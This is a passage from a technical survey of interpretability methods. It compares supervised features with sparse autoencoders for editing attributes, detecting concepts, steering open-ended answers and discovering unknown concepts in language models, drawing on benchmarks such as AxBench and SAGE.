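For that problem, the most direct check is to swap the whole vector at the same location, which RAVEL and MIB include as a baseline. If this swap should produce the source's answer but has no effect, a learned feature that succeeds at that location probably depends on a dormant route or on effects that normally cancel out. Researchers can then retrain the feature to match the whole vector's effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did, and see whether it still works.

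## Comparisons on detection, steering and discovery

RAVEL and most of MIB test whether a method can swap a known concept between two inputs. Other comparisons of supervised and unsupervised features cover editing names in a sentence, detecting concepts in text, steering open-ended answers and finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. Supervised methods usually do better when the concept is known, but their lead over SAEs ranges from large to almost nothing, depending on how researchers train the SAE and choose its latents.

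### Editing names with a supervised dictionary

Makelov and colleagues study indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. They describe each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first. They then assume that an attention head's output a(p) on prompt p is roughly its average output plus one vector for each attribute:

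$$a(p)\approx \mathbb{E}[a]+u_{\text{next}}+u_{\text{repeated}}+u_{\text{order}}$$

To find the vector for "Mary" as the next name, they average the head's output over all prompts where Mary should come next, and subtract the overall average:

$$u_{\text{next}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\mid \text{next}=\text{Mary}\big]-\mathbb{E}[a]$$

The vectors for all the values of the three attributes make up a supervised dictionary. It resembles an SAE's decoder, except that every vector has a known meaning and always has the same strength. To change the next name from Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's.

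Averaging isolates an attribute only if it varies independently of the others. In the earlier example with two concepts that usually agree, the average vector for A = 1 is (1, 0.8), so adding it would change B almost as much as A. The method suits sentences built from templates, where researchers can combine names and orders freely.

Makelov and colleagues score an edit by comparing it with a real swap. For the swap, they run the model on a version of the prompt that differs only in the attribute they want to change, and copy over the outputs of a group of heads. Edit accuracy is how often the model predicts the same next token after the edit as after the swap.

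An SAE could get a high edit accuracy without separating anything. If it had one latent for every combination of names and order, exchanging one latent for another would replace the whole vector. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the vector an edit removes. If latent i has value fᵢ and direction uᵢ, and the reconstruction is â with offset b, the latent's weight is

$$w_i=\frac{f_i\,u_i\cdot(\hat a-b)}{\lVert \hat a-b\rVert^2}$$

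The weights of the active latents add up to 1, and the size of an edit is the total weight of the latents it removes. A good edit has high accuracy without removing much more than the supervised dictionary does.

In the first version of the study, from 2024, SAEs controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. For the final version, published in 2025, Makelov and colleagues also trained gated and top-k SAEs on the task's sentences and improved the way they chose SAEs for editing. They allowed each edit to remove one latent and add one, as a supervised edit does. Ordinary SAEs were still much worse than the supervised dictionary, but gated and especially top-k SAEs were competitive with it. These SAEs did best when the algorithm could choose any active latents, rather than starting with those whose activity best matched the attribute.

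SAEs can therefore learn directions that are nearly as useful as supervised ones, at least for this task. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the training sentences differed mainly in three attributes and Makelov and colleagues set the top-k SAEs to use exactly three latents per vector. Researchers would need to know a task's structure to choose that number. Ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task's sentences.

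### Testing public SAEs with SAGE

This method takes a lot of preparation. Makelov and colleagues relied on earlier research to know which heads mattered, and they needed a separate SAE for each location they edited. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automate the first step and avoid the need for a separate SAE at each location. They test public SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

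They start with pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. For each connection between two attention heads, they estimate how much the model's output would change if the connection carried its value from the other prompt. If e is the value and L measures the model's preference between two answers, the estimate is

$$\Delta L\approx (e_{\text{other}}-e)\cdot\tfrac12\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{other}}}\right)$$

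The estimates for all connections take one forward pass and one backward pass per prompt, so there is no need to intervene on each connection separately. Venhoff and colleagues average these estimates over 250 pairs and compute supervised dictionaries for the heads with the largest effects.

They then use SAEs trained on the residual stream to reconstruct each head's output. Since the head adds its output to the stream, some of the latents active there should represent what it added. They keep the active latents whose directions match the head's output at least as well as the average, and refit their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error.

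The supervised dictionary succeeded in more than 90% of edits on the sentences about two people. Two SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did poorly at changing the repeated name or the order of the names, even when an edit could change 16 latents. Venhoff and colleagues also tested induction, in which the model must continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The supervised dictionary succeeded in over 80% of edits on all three models. With 16 edits, the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B succeeded 40% to 50% of the time in the group of connections where editing had the clearest effect. Larger dictionaries generally did better.

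The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which also corrects the main fault of the L1 penalty, but they still performed far worse than the supervised dictionary. This suggests that training on the task's own sentences helped the gated and top-k SAEs in Makelov and colleagues' study. However, the Gemma SAEs were at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because they were trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream rather than the output of one head.

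### Detecting concepts

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares methods on 500 concepts instead of a few attributes. It covers two layers in each of two models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts come from Neuronpedia's LLM-generated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues used a language model to generate training texts that express it, and took ordinary answers from Gemma as negative examples. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 for testing detection. The test examples included difficult negatives that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, one could be a text about a bank that lends money.

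AUROC measures detection performance. It is the chance that a method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows average results for detection and for steering, which the next subsection describes.

| Method | What it learns from | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
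| LoReFT fine-tuning | Example answers | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Example answers | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Example answers | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Labels | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | No labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen by AUROC | Labels to choose the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | Positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Labels | 0.940 | 0.098 |
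| Supervised steering vector | Example answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | Labels | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means is the average hidden vector for positive examples minus the average for negative ones. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a small number of parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

SAEs detected concepts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.695, when Wu and colleagues used the latent that came with each description. When they instead used the training labels to choose the latent that detected each concept best, the AUROC rose to 0.917, close to the best supervised methods. Most of the SAEs' deficit therefore came from the descriptions, and the dictionaries usually contained a good detector. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract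 concepts.

But 0.917 isn't very impressive on this test, because a classifier that only counts the words in a text, without using Gemma, scores 0.914. The generated texts probably use obvious words for each concept, which leaves little room for a better representation to score higher. Wu and colleagues also tested the methods with only about 1% positive examples, which is closer to ordinary text, and the ranking changed little.

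Sparse probing tests whether an SAE captures a concept in a few latents. Researchers train a classifier on a small number of latents, then compare it with classifiers trained on neurons or on other SAEs' latents. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues tested four concepts and found that the gains from adding latents became small only once a probe used at least ten.

The choice of task matters here too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests sparse probing on many classification tasks. Scores on one news task range only from 0.944 to 0.978, so no method can gain much on it, while scores on another task range from 0.551 to 0.856.

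A July 2026 result suggests that small changes to the SAE's loss may not help. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two BatchTopK SAEs for a small Pythia model, one trained with an extra loss term. The SAEs have nearly the same sparsity and reconstruction error. On 113 labelled tasks, probes with one, two or five latents did no better with the extra term. The experiment covers only one pair of SAEs and doesn't compare them with supervised features.

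### Steering open-ended answers

For steering, Wu and colleagues gave Gemma ordinary instructions and tried to make it include a concept in its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

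where c, i and f are the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but the score is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that repeats the concept endlessly therefore scores 0 if it has nothing to do with the instruction. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

Prompting did best by a wide margin. Among the methods that steer along a single direction, only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning. The difference in means beat the SAE on 59% of concepts, and ReFT-r1 beat it on 82%. The SAE's deficit was therefore fairly small compared with a simple average but large compared with ReFT-r1. (The benchmark doesn't test DAS, though several of its authors had worked on DAS and RAVEL.)

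Supervision alone didn't make a method good at steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but scored below the SAE for steering. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept of strength c raises only the first of two neurons, while something unrelated, n, raises both:

$$h=(c+n,\ n)$$

Suppose one neuron holds c + n and a second holds n, where c is the concept of interest and n is another variable. A probe can recover c exactly by subtracting the second neuron from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the hidden vector has the same effect as raising c by 2 and lowering n by 1. If c and n are uncorrelated, the difference in means points along (1, 0), and adding it changes only c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make the related point that an SAE's encoder is used for detection, so its decoder is the more natural source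 of steering directions.

Training on the model's output didn't guarantee a high score either. The supervised steering vector is trained to make the example answers more probable, but it had the lowest score of all. ReFT-r1 also trains on the example answers, but it scales the change by how strongly the direction detects the concept in the text, and penalises weaker activity elsewhere. Its much higher score suggests that these constraints matter, though Wu and colleagues don't test each one separately in their main results.

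### Choosing latents by their effect

The SAE's steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, when labels were used to choose a better detector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains this by distinguishing latents that respond to a concept in the input from those that make the model write about it.

They begin by multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to predict tokens. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they greatly increase the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the increase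 in

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

compared with the model's ordinary prediction. This takes one run per latent and no labels.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2, input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores mainly in the last third. A latent at layer 8 that activated on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Greatly increasing its activation made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words such as "hair", and increasing its activation produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

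When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no clear difference. Filtering also helped within the later layers, so the improvement didn't come only from excluding latents in early layers. But this test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

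AxBench provides a more independent test. The table shows steering scores on Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

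With the filter, SAEs come close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But at layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement over the original figure appears before any filtering, so that part must come from other differences between the two experiments.

The filter also removes concepts whose latents have low output scores from the SAE's average, but not from the averages for LoRA and ReFT-r1. The remaining concepts might be easier for every method. A fairer test would compare all the methods on the concepts that pass the filter, or let researchers look for another latent when the first one fails.

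Jørgensen and Hansen take up the second idea by replacing the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that people have added to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measure how much of each post it is active on and find the tag that this activity predicts best, after correcting for how common each tag is. They drop latents with very low output scores and keep the 50 best latent-tag matches.

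Jørgensen and Hansen report that these latents steer Gemma about as well as LoRA does on AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Latents chosen only for how well they matched the tags also controlled the concepts surprisingly well. This result is more favourable to detection than AxBench's, perhaps because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches.

Because the test keeps only the best 50 matches, the SAE largely determines which concepts are included. The results are good evidence that some SAE latents work well for steering, but much weaker evidence that an SAE will have such a latent for a concept someone needs to control. RAVEL, MIB and AxBench test the second claim.

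### When concepts are correlated

AxBench measures whether a concept appears in the answer, but not whether steering also changes other concepts. Mueller and colleagues tested both detection and side effects in their experiment on voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They generated about 383,000 training sentences from a grammar, which let them choose how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They kept the language models fixed and changed only the featurisers' training data.

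Supervised probes recovered the concepts clearly better than SAEs, as measured by the mean correlation coefficient. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between paired texts, were the best unsupervised method. SAEs trained on these sentences did about as well as public SAEs trained on far more varied text, so training on general text didn't hurt much here.

Probes scored roughly the same until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.5, and then got worse. Most other methods also got worse above 0.5, but sparse shift autoencoders stayed fairly stable until the concepts were perfectly correlated. High correlations are difficult because few examples contain one concept without the other. For two yes-or-no concepts that are each present half of the time, the share of examples with exactly one present is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. This is 25% at a correlation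 of 0.5 but only 5% at 0.9.

These results make detection look like the main problem, but steering had more serious faults. The researchers measured side effects with two scores. Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log probability of value j when they steer with the latent chosen for value i. Then

$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|},\qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ji}|}$$

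The sums leave out values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Selectivity is high if a latent affects little besides its own concept. Independence is high if the latents for other concepts have little effect on that concept. Each cell below gives the mean, with the highest individual score in brackets.

| Method and correlation | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma 2 2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma 2 2B |
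|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE, 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| ReLU SAE, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-k SAE, 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| Top-k SAE, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Sparse shift autoencoder, 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.22 (0.29) |
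| Sparse shift autoencoder, 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.21 (0.51) |

A selectivity of 0.3 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. But for a sentiment latent, that sum covers eight values of the other three concepts, so the average side effect is about 40% of the intended one. This is still large for latents that looked almost perfectly disentangled when measured by DCI. A few latents did much better than the average, so a single successful example of steering is poor evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

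The scores were hardly lower at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1, and some were higher. Correlated training data therefore can't be the main cause of the side effects. Sparse shift autoencoders had the best scores on Pythia at the high correlation, but no clear advantage on Gemma, so their better detection scores didn't reliably lead to better steering.

The side effects were predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the change in log odds was close to the sum of the changes from steering with each alone, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. If the effects also grow in proportion to the steering strength, researchers could in principle combine latents to cancel the unwanted effects. Suppose each of two latents, steered at strength 1, raises its own concept by 1 and the other by 0.4. Steering the first at 1.19 and the second at −0.48 would raise the first concept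 by about 1 and leave the second almost unchanged. But measuring these effects would require labels for every concept that might change.

### Searching for unknown concepts

Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when researchers already know which concepts they want. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that SAEs may be worse for such tasks, but argue that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering concepts nobody has specified. They point out that the concept is an input to the method in the tasks with negative results, whereas they argue that recent studies with positive results used SAEs to find the concept.

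In one of their examples, medical researchers want to know what in patients' notes predicts a poor outcome. They could run the notes through a language model, find the SAE latents whose activity predicts the outcome, and read the texts that activate those latents. A probe trained on the outcome might predict it more accurately, but its direction could mix many concepts and would have no description. Peng and colleagues suggest similar searches for concepts that bias a model's output, or for misleading correlations that an existing predictor relies on.

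Makelov and colleagues' experiments give this division some support. Even in SAEs trained on general web text, many latents had a clear interpretation in terms of the names and their order, with an F1 score above 0.8. (F1 combines how often the description is right with how many cases it covers.) Yet the ordinary SAEs trained on web text were especially bad at editing those attributes. A latent can therefore help people notice a concept even if it is a poor tool for changing it. But Makelov and colleagues chose the interpretations from a list based on attributes they already knew, so this doesn't show that someone without the list would have found them.

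Discovery also depends on how complete and stable the dictionary is. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues looked for known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species in SAEs of different sizes. They recovered both general and specific concepts best with 65,000 or 131,000 latents, which suggests that larger dictionaries are better for an open-ended search. But Paulo and Belrose found that many latents appear with only one random seed, so a single SAE will probably miss some concepts.

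AxBench gives a more direct reason for caution, because a search is only useful if people can tell what a latent represents. Latents detected the concepts in their accompanying descriptions with an AUROC of only 0.695. Labels can identify a better latent for a detection task, but someone looking for an unknown concept has no such labels and may believe a wrong description.

Testing many latents can also produce findings by chance. With 16,384 latents, a test at the usual 5% level would produce about 800 apparent predictors of an outcome even if none were related to it. Researchers therefore need to check a promising latent on new data, and to test whether its description still predicts the outcome when people or another model apply it to new texts.

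The evidence that unsupervised featurisers help discover concepts comes mainly from successful applications, which are weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Such a comparison couldn't include DAS, because researchers must specify the concept before training it. PCA, clustering, or a language model that reads the texts and suggests concepts would be more suitable baselines. Supervised methods become useful once a search has produced a candidate concept. Researchers can label examples of it, train a probe to detect it more accurately, or use DAS to test whether the language model's answers depend on it.
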